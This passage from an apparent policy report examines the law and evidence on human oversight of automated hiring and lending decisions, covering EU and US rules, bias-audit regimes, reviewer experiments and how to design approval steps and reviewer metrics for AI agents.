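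From December 2027, an employer that uses a listed system will have to assign trained people to oversee it, inform workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace, and tell applicants when the system helps make decisions about them. The employer won't have to have a person approve each rejection. Unlike a lender, a private employer generally won't have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

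Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets the ban as covering recruitment. A video interview tool that rates a candidate's enthusiasm from facial expressions would therefore be unlawful in the EU even if a recruiter reviewed every rating.

National employment law can also require a human. In Germany, a dismissal is valid only in writing with a handwritten signature, so software alone can't dismiss an employee. As with an American tax return, the signature doesn't show that the signer read the file.

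### Why discrimination law binds US employers

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason. A private employer can therefore generally let software choose whom to dismiss. Unlike a lender, it also has no general duty to give a rejected applicant reasons.

Discrimination law binds the employer. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal statutes cover disability, and age for people 40 and over. These laws apply to the employer's actions and practices, with no exception for software. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hires, most of them men, and the model learns to mark down graduates of women's colleges. The company can't defend itself by saying that no employee saw those applications. A recruiter's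 approval of the shortlist wouldn't be a defence either, because the recruiter also acts for the company.

Title VII covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. An employer whose test excludes far more women than men has to show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Congress wrote this rule into the statute in 1991, so a federal agency can't remove it by amending a regulation, the way the CFPB did for lending.

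In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue, but they need evidence about hundreds of other applicants, which usually only the employer or its software supplier has.

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, might give applicants more information. It requires an employer that uses an outside company's background report to show it to the applicant before rejecting her because of it. In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold, a supplier of hiring software, arguing that its assessments of candidates are such reports. If they are right, applicants could see and dispute an assessment before being rejected, a chance that borrowers do not get before a lender refuses them.

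### State and city rules

States and cities have added their own rules, but none of the rules in this table that are now in force requires a person to make the decision.

| Rule | What the employer has to do | Does a human have to take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773, since January 2026 | Avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect or uses zip codes as a proxy for a protected group; give notice that it uses AI | No |
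| California's civil rights regulations, since October 2025 | Avoid automated systems that discriminate; keep the related records for four years | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates | No, but enough human judgement takes a tool outside the law |
| California's SB 7, vetoed in October 2025 | Give notice before using a tool and after using it to discipline or dismiss someone | Yes, for discipline, dismissal and removal from a platform |

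California's civil rights regulations cover systems that help a person make an employment decision as well as systems that make the decision themselves, so adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system. Under the state's privacy regulations, however, enough human involvement ends the duties on automated decisions. An employer could therefore satisfy the privacy regulations by hiring good reviewers and still violate the civil rights regulations because its tool screens out older applicants. The civil rights regulations also give employers a reason to test for bias, since that testing is relevant if someone sues.

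New York City's audit checks whether a tool favours one group. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 600 men (20%) and 56 of 400 women (14%). The women's *impact ratio* is 14 divided by 20, or 0.7. The employer has to publish that figure but can keep using the tool, because the city sets no minimum ratio. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it wouldn't reveal that a tool rejects people over 50.

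An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 risks a lawsuit, so employers have a reason to argue that the law doesn't cover their tool. The city's rules make that fairly easy, because they cover a score only if it is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion that people reached by other means. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and nobody outside can check. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked at 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it didn't apply to them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

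### The California veto

SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, came closest to a European rule. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to remove one from a platform. An employer that relied primarily on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file, a supervisor's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. Uber's risk team would not have met this requirement in the three cases where it couldn't show what it had considered. The bill did not require a human reviewer for hiring decisions.

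Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, he objected that it would require businesses using even the most innocuous tools to give notice, and that its restrictions were too broad and didn't directly address misuse. He also wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, and its union backers had argued that it left employers free to use the tools and only required a human in decisions that could take away people's livelihoods. That answers part of the veto. The complaint about notices is fair, since an employer might have had to send them for routine scheduling software, but it doesn't apply to the human reviewer, whom most employers would have needed only a few times a year. The privacy regulations are also a weak substitute, because they leave out smaller businesses and let software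 dismiss someone as long as the worker gets the notices and, usually, an opt-out or an appeal.

McNerney introduced a successor, SB 947, in February 2026. New California laws usually take effect on 1 January, so employers there should confirm the bill's outcome before the new year.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplied the software, rather than the employers that rejected him. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions and that discrimination law doesn't cover software suppliers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead. She reasoned that employers may have delegated their traditional role of rejecting candidates to Workday, which could make it their agent and so directly liable. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

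In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. Applicants aged 40 or over could ask to join if they had applied through Workday's system since September 2020 and it had not recommended them. Workday told the court that its software had processed about 1.1 billion rejections in that period, so the group could be enormous. In July 2025 she extended the case to applicants scored or screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought.

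None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Mobley still has to show that it disadvantaged older applicants, and a court can break up the collective later if their situations differ too much. Many employers configure the software themselves, so applicants to different employers may have faced quite different filters. It is also unsettled whether applicants can sue over disparate impact under the age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts have held that only employees can, but neither decision binds a court in California.

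The agency theory matters even if Mobley loses. If a supplier can be liable for its tool's rejections, it has a reason to test the tool across all its customers, and only the supplier has data from all of them. An employer that hires ten people a year has too few cases to notice a pattern. But the employer remains liable too, and a contract that makes the supplier pay doesn't change what the employer owes the applicant.

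### What British employers believed

The ICO reported on automated recruitment on 31 March 2026 after examining the practices of more than 30 employers. It found that many of them probably made solely automated decisions, although employers commonly thought a person was involved. The group is too small to show how common this mistake is across Britain, but it does show that the mistake isn't limited to a few careless firms.

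A hiring process can involve people at several stages and still reject an applicant without anyone considering her. Suppose a recruiter chooses the test questions, sets the pass mark at 60, interviews the people who pass and makes the offer. If an applicant scores 58, nobody considers her individually, because the recruiter set the pass mark for everyone before she applied and interviews only those who reach it. Employers can easily overlook this because they see people involved throughout the process.

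British law now generally lets employers reject a job applicant using software alone if they provide the safeguards for solely automated decisions, such as human intervention on request. An employer that wrongly believes a person made the decision won't offer the applicant these safeguards.

### The first sift

A rule that a person must decide is much easier to follow for dismissals than for the first sift of job applications. Suppose a call centre receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs. Software rejects 900, and a recruiter reads the other 100. Reading the 900 at five minutes each would take 75 hours, or two working weeks. If the same call centre dismisses 20 people a year and a manager spends two hours on each case, that takes 40 hours a year.

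Under the European guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, automated decisions may be necessary for a contract when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant ones. The employer can then use the contract exception if it offers human intervention to those who ask. It is less clear that 1,000 applications would be enough.

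A dismissed driver knows at once that the app has locked her out and has every reason to object, but a rejected applicant often learns only that other candidates were a better fit. The employer doesn't notice the mistake either. An applicant might have spent two years caring for her mother and explained this in her cover letter. If the software marks down gaps in employment without weighing her explanation, she is among the 900 it rejects. The call centre's recruiter sees 100 good candidates and hires 20 who do well, so the tool appears to work, and the records would look the same if it had rejected 50 better candidates.

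This should be compared with how recruiters actually screen applications, not with a thoughtful person reading everything. A recruiter who spent ten seconds on each of the 900 applications would take two and a half hours, and might also have missed the cover letter. Some recruiters stop reading once they have enough good candidates. Software at least applies the same criteria to every application.

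But that consistency is also a danger when many employers buy the same tool. One hurried recruiter may reject the applicant for her two-year gap, while another doesn't notice it and invites her to an interview. If fifty call centres use the same model with similar settings, it may reject her fifty times for the same reason. Mobley's allegation of more than a hundred rejections describes this kind of repetition, whether or not he can prove the cause.

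An employer can make screening less risky by separating facts from judgements. If the job legally requires a licence, software can reject applicants who say they don't have one. This resembles the till example in the ICO's draft guidance. The applicant can see the reason and correct a wrong answer, whereas a score for "reliability" gives them nothing to correct.

For the rest, the recruiter could read a random 50 of the 900 rejected applications, which would take a little over four hours. If the software had wrongly rejected 45 people, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. On average it would include only two or three, so more than 40 would stay rejected unless the employer then fixed the tool and reran the sift. The sample tests the software, but the 850 applicants whose files nobody opened have still had a solely automated decision. The rejection email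 should tell them so and give them an easy way to ask for a human review.

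## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a system's errors, but in experiments on hiring and lending they often reproduced its biases or rejected its good advice. A recruiter who reads 50 randomly chosen rejections still has to recognise any wrongful ones. Her chances of doing so seem to depend on what information she has that the software lacks. Whether her changes improve the results overall also depends on how often the software is wrong.

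### Participants who followed a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would correct a hiring tool that favoured one race. They analysed 1,526 selections made by 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online panel. For each selection, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similarly good work histories. The fifth had the wrong background for the job and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who rejected him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

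The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| What the simulated tool did | Share of its recommendations that went to White candidates | How often participants gave White candidates two of the three places |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no advice | – | 49% |
| Treated both groups equally | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
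| Recommended only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched the tool's recommendations almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and they rejected its recommendations only about one time in ten when its bias was extreme. When the tool recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates.

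The tool in this study never recommended an unsuitable candidate, so the results don't show that people would follow such a recommendation. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate, and each choice was defensible by itself. Each participant also saw only one set of extremely biased recommendations, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. But a recruiter who approves one shortlist at a time also has little chance to notice one.

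Most participants weren't professional recruiters, though hiring experience made no clear difference to the results. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original 2,300 selections, and the researchers excluded those selections from the analysis. The tool had never recommended him, so these participants probably weren't paying attention. Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing, and this seemed to shift their choices by up to 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

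### Professionals who ignored good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with human resources and banking professionals, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, just over 500 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a sum of money to pay back to a lender. Then 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers paid them according to how well an applicant they had chosen had actually done.

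About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others got advice from either a "fair" AI model, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told them which kind they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference to how closely the professionals followed the AI's advice. Neither group followed it closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendation, but they earned no more with AI than without it. The models were trained on the same applicants the professionals were choosing between, so their advice was probably better than a real lender's model could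 offer.

The generic AI still influenced the professionals. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, and they favoured Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, professionals no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals thus ignored much of the AI's useful advice but adopted part of its bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

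Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether they had been right to do so, which recruiters rarely get in practice.

It isn't obvious why one group copied its tool and the other largely ignored it. Perhaps people follow advice more readily when the candidates look equally good. The professionals also stated their preferences before seeing any advice, which may have made them more attached to those preferences. Research on courts is mixed too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on judges and algorithms, cites several studies in which people often overrode the algorithm's recommendation. It also cites a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their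 predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

### Recruiters who also searched for themselves

The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters look for people to contact about vacancies. For each vacancy, an AI system suggests 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can skip these suggestions or check them before searching the database themselves. They don't see candidates' names, photos or gender.

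Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each selection method, they divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means women were under-represented.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's selection rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
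| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the suggestions, all contacts | 0.85 |
| – contacts they took from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – contacts they then found by searching | 0.88 |

The recruiters who checked the suggestions improved on them. For those vacancies, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top suggestions and 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the list. The model may have learned its bias from older decisions, made when recruiters could still see names and photos.

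It is less certain that people and AI together did better than people alone. The recruiters chose which vacancies to use the suggestions for, so the vacancies may have differed in ways that affect the ratio. The paper gives the difference between the two ratios as 0.063, but the averages it reports, 0.854 and 0.813, are 0.041 apart. The ratio also counts everyone with a CV online, qualified or not. If Jobindex fills many vacancies for electricians, it will contact more men than women even without discrimination. Kaya works for Jobindex, though the analysis includes results unfavorable to the company's model.

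These recruiters could open any CV in the database and add people the AI had missed, and the contacts they found this way were the most balanced group. A reviewer who sees only the AI's shortlist can approve or reject it but can't find the people it leaves out.

### Loan officers

Loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses neither gained nor lost much on average by departing from an AI model's recommendations, according to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The company let AI decide alone from 2021, but brought people back in mid-2023 because the model was refusing too many applicants under a cap on interest rates. The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer decides after meeting online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

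These officers often overruled the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the approved loans with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The officers did better in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because their bad changes cost more than their good ones earned.

The officers did worse on complex applications, at the busiest hours, in the half hour before dinner, and when they had a personal connection to the borrower. They also did worse late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. The study covers only approved loans, which leaves out much of what lenders employ reviewers to do. Its figures don't include the money saved when an officer stopped a bad loan that the AI would have made, or the money lost when an officer refused a good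 one.

Human reviewers did better in a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that loan evaluators improved on an already accurate algorithm by overriding it in a small number of cases, but frequent disagreement made decisions worse. They did best when they could see the main factors behind a recommendation and disagreed mainly where those factors seemed to contradict each other. Seeing the factors hardly changed how often they disagreed but made their disagreements more accurate. They wrongly refused fewer borrowers without approving many more who later defaulted.

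Two other randomised experiments suggest that the form of the advice matters. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied lenders who supplied goods on credit, and gave half of them a slider to adjust a machine's credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, the lenders with the slider reduced their credit risk more than those without it. In an experiment by Hoong, loan specialists made better decisions with a simplified AI signal than with the exact risk score or no AI. A simplified signal may give loan specialists more reason to use what they can see in the application.

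More evidence should come from *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), a registered trial that gives an AI assistant to a randomly chosen group of bank loan officers. The trial period is due to end on 30 September 2026.

### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision or spoil a right one, so the value of review depends on three rates:

- *e* is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong;
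- *d* is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects;
- *f* is the share of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes.

Suppose the machine's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors but wrongly changes a share *f* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is then *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, that is, if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

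Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions and its reviewers have *d* = 40% and *f* = 2%. All the figures in this example are invented.

| System's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

At an error rate of 5%, review removes a net ten errors. If each case takes five minutes, the lender pays for 833 hours of work to remove them. At 1%, the same reviewers leave more than two and a half times as many errors as they started with. Their skill is unchanged, but they have fewer errors to find and slightly more correct decisions to spoil.

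These reviewers break even at an error rate of *f* / (*d* + *f*), or about 4.8%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one to do better than break even. At 1%, she has to be more than 99 times as likely, and few people could be that selective after a few minutes with a file.

A business can tell whether review reduces errors without knowing all three rates. For a yes-or-no decision, review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. In the example, 51% of the changes are right when the system's error rate is 5%, but only 17% are when it is 1%. A high override rate therefore proves little by itself, because the reviewers could be catching errors or overturning correct decisions.

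The three rates also affect each other. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI seemed to "fall asleep at the wheel". If reviewers pay less attention as a system improves, they will catch a smaller share of its errors, though they may also change fewer correct decisions to wrong ones. In the extreme case, a clerk who confirms everything has *d* and *f* both at zero and leaves accuracy unchanged.

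As models improve, having a person review every decision can make the results less accurate. If a tax program already calculates every total correctly, for example, a reviewer who changes one can only introduce an error. Reviewing every decision then needs a justification other than accuracy.

Whether human review is worthwhile depends partly on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose one supplier payment in a thousand is fraudulent and the same reviewers check 10,000 payments. They stop four of the ten fraudulent payments and wrongly hold up about 200 genuine ones. If each delay costs €10, the delays cost €2,000 in total. The review is then worthwhile if the four frauds would have cost more than €2,000 plus the reviewers' wages, which is an average of €500 per fraud before wages. Reviewing large transfers would easily meet that threshold, but reviewing €20 orders of printer paper would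 not.

Costs are harder to compare in lending and hiring, because wrongful refusals usually go undiscovered. The calculation also doesn't account for who is harmed by the errors. A system that makes few errors, but most of them about one group, could easily pass this test and still be unlawful.

### Choosing which cases to review

A business can also get better results from human review by limiting it to cases where the system is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors in the last row of the table are among 1,000 cases that the system marked as uncertain. If the same reviewers read only those cases, they correct 32 errors and spoil about 18 good decisions, which leaves 86 errors instead of 258. They also have ten times as long for each case, which should help them catch more errors.

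This works only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the example, the system assigns high confidence to the other 20 errors, so no reviewer sees them. An AI agent would make the same kind of error if it misread a payslip and assigned complete confidence to its reading.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that human review of uncertain cases can also harm the people it should protect. Suppose a model predicts with low confidence that an applicant will repay, so the lender's system passes her file to a loan officer, who refuses her. If officers do this more often to applicants from a protected group, that group ends up worse off than if the model had decided alone. Predictions are often less certain for groups that are rare in a model's data, so their members may face this review more often. The paper also finds no reason to expect that officers' overrides of uncertain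 refusals will systematically help these groups. Lu's more hopeful results came from evaluators who could see the reasons for a recommendation and used them to decide when to disagree.

Selecting cases can take more time than it saves, as Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) found when they audited their own CV sorter. Their paper, *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, describes a tool in use at a national platform for academic jobs. The tool suggests the order in which a hiring committee should read applications, but the committee makes all the decisions. The committee labels a few CVs as relevant or not, and the tool reorders the rest based on those labels.

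The audit used 300 artificial CVs, half of them relevant to the vacancy, and no human reviewers. A committee that read the CVs in the trained tool's order would have found 95% of the relevant ones after reading 49% of the pile. In an arbitrary order, it would have had to read 95% of the pile. The first version of the test was partly misleading, because the language model that wrote the CVs had made the better candidates' CVs longer. Sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best candidates at the top. The researchers then had a model write new CVs of similar length, and the tool's ordering was still close to the best possible.

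The researchers describe the tool as leaving every decision to people, but it saves reading time only if the committee stops reading before the end. If the committee stops once it has seen 95% of the relevant candidates, seven of the 150 go unread. Those seven are eliminated because the software ranked them too low to be read, without anyone deciding to reject them.

In an early version of the tool, the committee labelled the CVs whose predicted relevance was least certain. This is a common way to train a model, and it resembles sending uncertain cases to a reviewer. In simulations with 120 labelled CVs, the committee had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant candidates, compared with 69% if it labelled CVs at random. Most of the uncertain CVs were irrelevant, so the committee read applications it could otherwise have skipped. But this method never lost a relevant candidate,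 while random labelling missed 3% to 4% of them. The extra reading could be worth it if avoiding wrongful rejections matters enough.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

If people are poor at catching errors, a law that requires them to do so may give false comfort. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people can't do the job the policies give them. He argues that the policies also make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed algorithms without fixing them. A public agency can answer criticism of its system by pointing out that an employee makes the final decision, and so can the company that sold the system. The blame for a bad decision falls on the employee, who didn't choose the system and may have had no time to question it.

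Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The experiments support Green's doubts about reviewers, but not the stronger claim that people can't do the job. Recruiters at Jobindex made the AI's list more balanced, and Lu's evaluators corrected an accurate algorithm. Both groups had more than a score to look at and a button to press. A law that only requires "a human" can't guarantee those conditions, so Green is right that legislators shouldn't assume them. Reviewers are also often short of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes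 Green as saying that the people who oversee Gmail's automated spam protection "are on a tight schedule".

Oversight rules can probably also make a flawed system look acceptable. The GDPR gives companies a reason to overstate a reviewer's role, and some may believe their own claims, like the British employers who thought a person was involved in their automated hiring decisions.

The argument about blame fits some of these fields better than others. When a US lender's model discriminates, the clerk who confirmed the scores usually owes nothing, but an accountant can owe a penalty for an error in an AI agent's draft. In any office, a manager may also blame the last person who handled a file, regardless of who is legally liable.

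Green's demand for evidence also applies to private lenders, although Green wrote about governments and a lender can't put its credit model to a public vote. If a bank tells its regulator that people check the model's decisions, the regulator could ask how many errors those people catch and how many they introduce.

### What review offers besides a second opinion

Defenders of human review reply that reviewers can learn facts the system never had. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes this from a case study of credit decisions and considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. There is some support from the Chinese loan officers, who added more value when their notes recorded information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why someone was suing the business. This mattered most when they overrode the AI. *Man and machine*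 describes similar evidence about judges. Extra details from the case reports made it easier to predict the decisions of judges who outperformed an algorithm, but not those of weaker judges.

But the effect on the loan officers' results was modest, and the complexity of an application and the officers' fatigue explained more of the variation than the extra information did. Meeting applicants lets an officer hear about a family's support, but it also lets her do a favour for someone she knows. The reply also doesn't apply to reviewers who never meet the people they assess. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study believed they were better than AI at judging a person's individual situation, but they had only the same few facts as the AI, so the experiment couldn't show whether they were right.

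The case for appeals is stronger, because people who ask for a review are more likely than average to have suffered an error. Suppose again that a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If 400 people appeal and 60 of those decisions (15%) are wrong, reviewers with *d* = 40% and *f* = 2% would correct 24 errors and wrongly change about seven correct decisions. The same reviewers did more harm than good when they checked everything. They should also correct more than 40% of the errors on appeal, since an applicant can bring evidence, as the nurse did with proof that she had repaid her car loan.

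These figures are invented too, and the experiments above did not include appeals. The example also shows the limits of appeals, since 40 people with a good case never asked for a review and 36 of the 60 who did still lost. Green is sceptical of review on request for related reasons. The example can justify having a good reviewer available, but it gives little indication of how many errors the system makes.

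Some defenders also value human oversight for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside the prevention of bias. Someone who loses her job may reasonably want a person to hear her out and answer for the decision, even if that person would have decided as the software did. This reason for oversight holds whatever the error rate, but only if the person listens and can explain the decision, which a clerk who sees only a name and a score can't do.

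Accountability can also change how people decide. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly judging its loan officers on how many of their loans defaulted. Afterwards, the information they gathered improved their results more and personal connections did less damage, apparently because the officers had a better reason to use their judgement. But complexity and fatigue did more damage than before, perhaps because the officers had more to think about and no extra time or energy.

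The person who answers for a decision needn't be the one who reviewed it. A lender's clerk who confirms 200 decisions a day has about two minutes to find an error in each. If she misses one, the lender may punish her, even though it was her manager who bought the model, set the quota and could have changed either.

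## How should an approval step and a legal review be set up?

Before an AI agent handles a real case, the manager who buys the system and sets the workload should decide what the agent may do alone, who approves everything else and what the approver will see. A lawyer should check the design at the same stage, while screens and contracts are still easy to change.

### Who is qualified to approve

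The law rarely requires the person who approves an AI agent's work to hold a particular qualification. A business may want a certified public accountant or an enrolled agent to approve tax positions that depend on judgement, but US federal law lets anyone with a PTIN sign a return for pay. An employee who prepares only her employer's returns doesn't need a PTIN, because the tax code doesn't count her as a paid preparer.

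A credit approver should have written authority to lend up to a stated amount. An officer who can only recommend a loan can't correct a wrongful refusal, so she wouldn't count as a reviewer under Colorado's Act or the European guidelines on Article 22. US federal law doesn't require written lending authority, though the EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders' staff to have adequate knowledge and competence.

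One person should prepare a payment and another should release it. This rule usually comes from company policy or the company's agreement with its bank, not from a statute. For job applications, the approver should be a manager who is trained to assess candidates and has the authority to reverse a rejection. Colorado's Act will require reviewers to have this training and authority, and the EU AI Act will require the same of people who oversee high-risk hiring tools.

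Reviewers need to be able to use their authority without getting into trouble. The ICO's *Human review*, a checklist from the UK regulator, asks for reviewers who are independent and can influence senior managers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when an employer measures how many cases a reviewer completes, overriding the system shouldn't damage her career. A sales manager who earns commission on each order is a poor choice to approve customer credit, even if she knows the customers well.

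Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI in software development, recommends that reviewers regularly do the task without help. A credit officer could decide two applications a month from the documents alone. The company can then compare her decisions with the agent's to check both.

### The parts of an approval step

An agent needs limits that it can't change. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes that an agent should take actions with outside consequences only if someone has already authorised that kind of action, and that a separate gate should check each action before it happens. Ahn hasn't built or tested this gate, but a payment system that pays only account numbers on a fixed list already works in much the same way.

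Deciding which actions need a person is harder. The UK government's guidance for civil servants, quoted in Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), lists sending emails and modifying records among the irreversible actions that a person must review first. That is too strict for an office that acknowledges 300 enquiries a week, since an unnecessary acknowledgement does no harm. But an email that refuses credit needs review, because the customer may buy elsewhere before anyone corrects a mistake.

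The approver's file should open with the original documents, and the agent's summary should link each figure to the page it came from. The file should also include specific questions for the approver. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. "Is this invoice correct?" is likely to prompt a generic check, so a better question is "Does the account number match the one we paid last month?", which directs the approver to the place where a fraud would show.

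When a decision depends on judgement, the approver should record her own view before seeing the agent's. For example, a credit officer would read the accounts, write "up to $10,000" and only then open the agent's proposal. Both *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommend this, because people who see a number first tend to stay close to it.

An officer may also reject good advice from the AI. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment stated their preferences first and then ignored much of the AI's good advice. A company can reduce this risk by asking the officer to name the document that settles a disagreement, and by passing the case to a second person if no document does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends requiring a reason for agreeing. If only disagreement needs a written reason, agreeing is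 always less work.

The time per case should determine the caseload. An officer who has two hours a day for credit files and needs 20 minutes for each can decide six, so a seventh waits until the next day. If a task can't wait that long, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises against putting it in an approval queue. The company has to either let the agent act alone within tight limits or keep it off the task.

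If nobody answers a request for approval, the agent should not act. If silence counted as consent, the most requests would go through unreviewed when the office is busiest. But delay can also cause harm. For example, a US employer that deposits its payroll taxes up to five days late normally owes a penalty of 2%, which rises to 10% after fifteen days. The system should remind the approver, then pass the request to a named deputy well before the deadline.

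An approval should cover one fixed version of the work. If the agent later changes the amount, the payee or a document, the approval should lapse. The company should record what the approver saw, their initial judgment, final decision and reason, and the version of the system. The ICO asks for a log of overrides with reasons, but a company that logs only overrides will have no evidence that reviewers considered the cases where they agreed with the system.

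### Measuring whether the review is real

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's early view that an organisation's monitoring should flag reviewers who always agree with the AI and can't show that they assessed the cases. The Dutch data protection authority's guidance of July 2025 also asks organisations to monitor reviewers through metrics, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

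| Measure | What a bad result reveals | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, compared with the system's error rate | The reviewer changes nothing although the system makes mistakes | She changes the wrong decisions |
| Median time per case | She can't have read the file | She left the file open and did something else |
| Share of planted errors she catches | She misses faults that she should recognise | Real errors are harder to spot |
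| A second person's fresh decision on a sample | Errors survive the review | Both people make the same mistake |

Suppose an agent prepares 400 credit files in a year and gets 20 of them wrong. The reviewer spends 20 minutes on each file and changes 20 decisions, so her override rate matches the system's 5% error rate. But only eight of her changes are right. Twelve of the original errors remain and she has added twelve new ones, so 24 files are now wrong. Her override rate and review time both look good, and only a fresh decision on a sample of files would show the problem.

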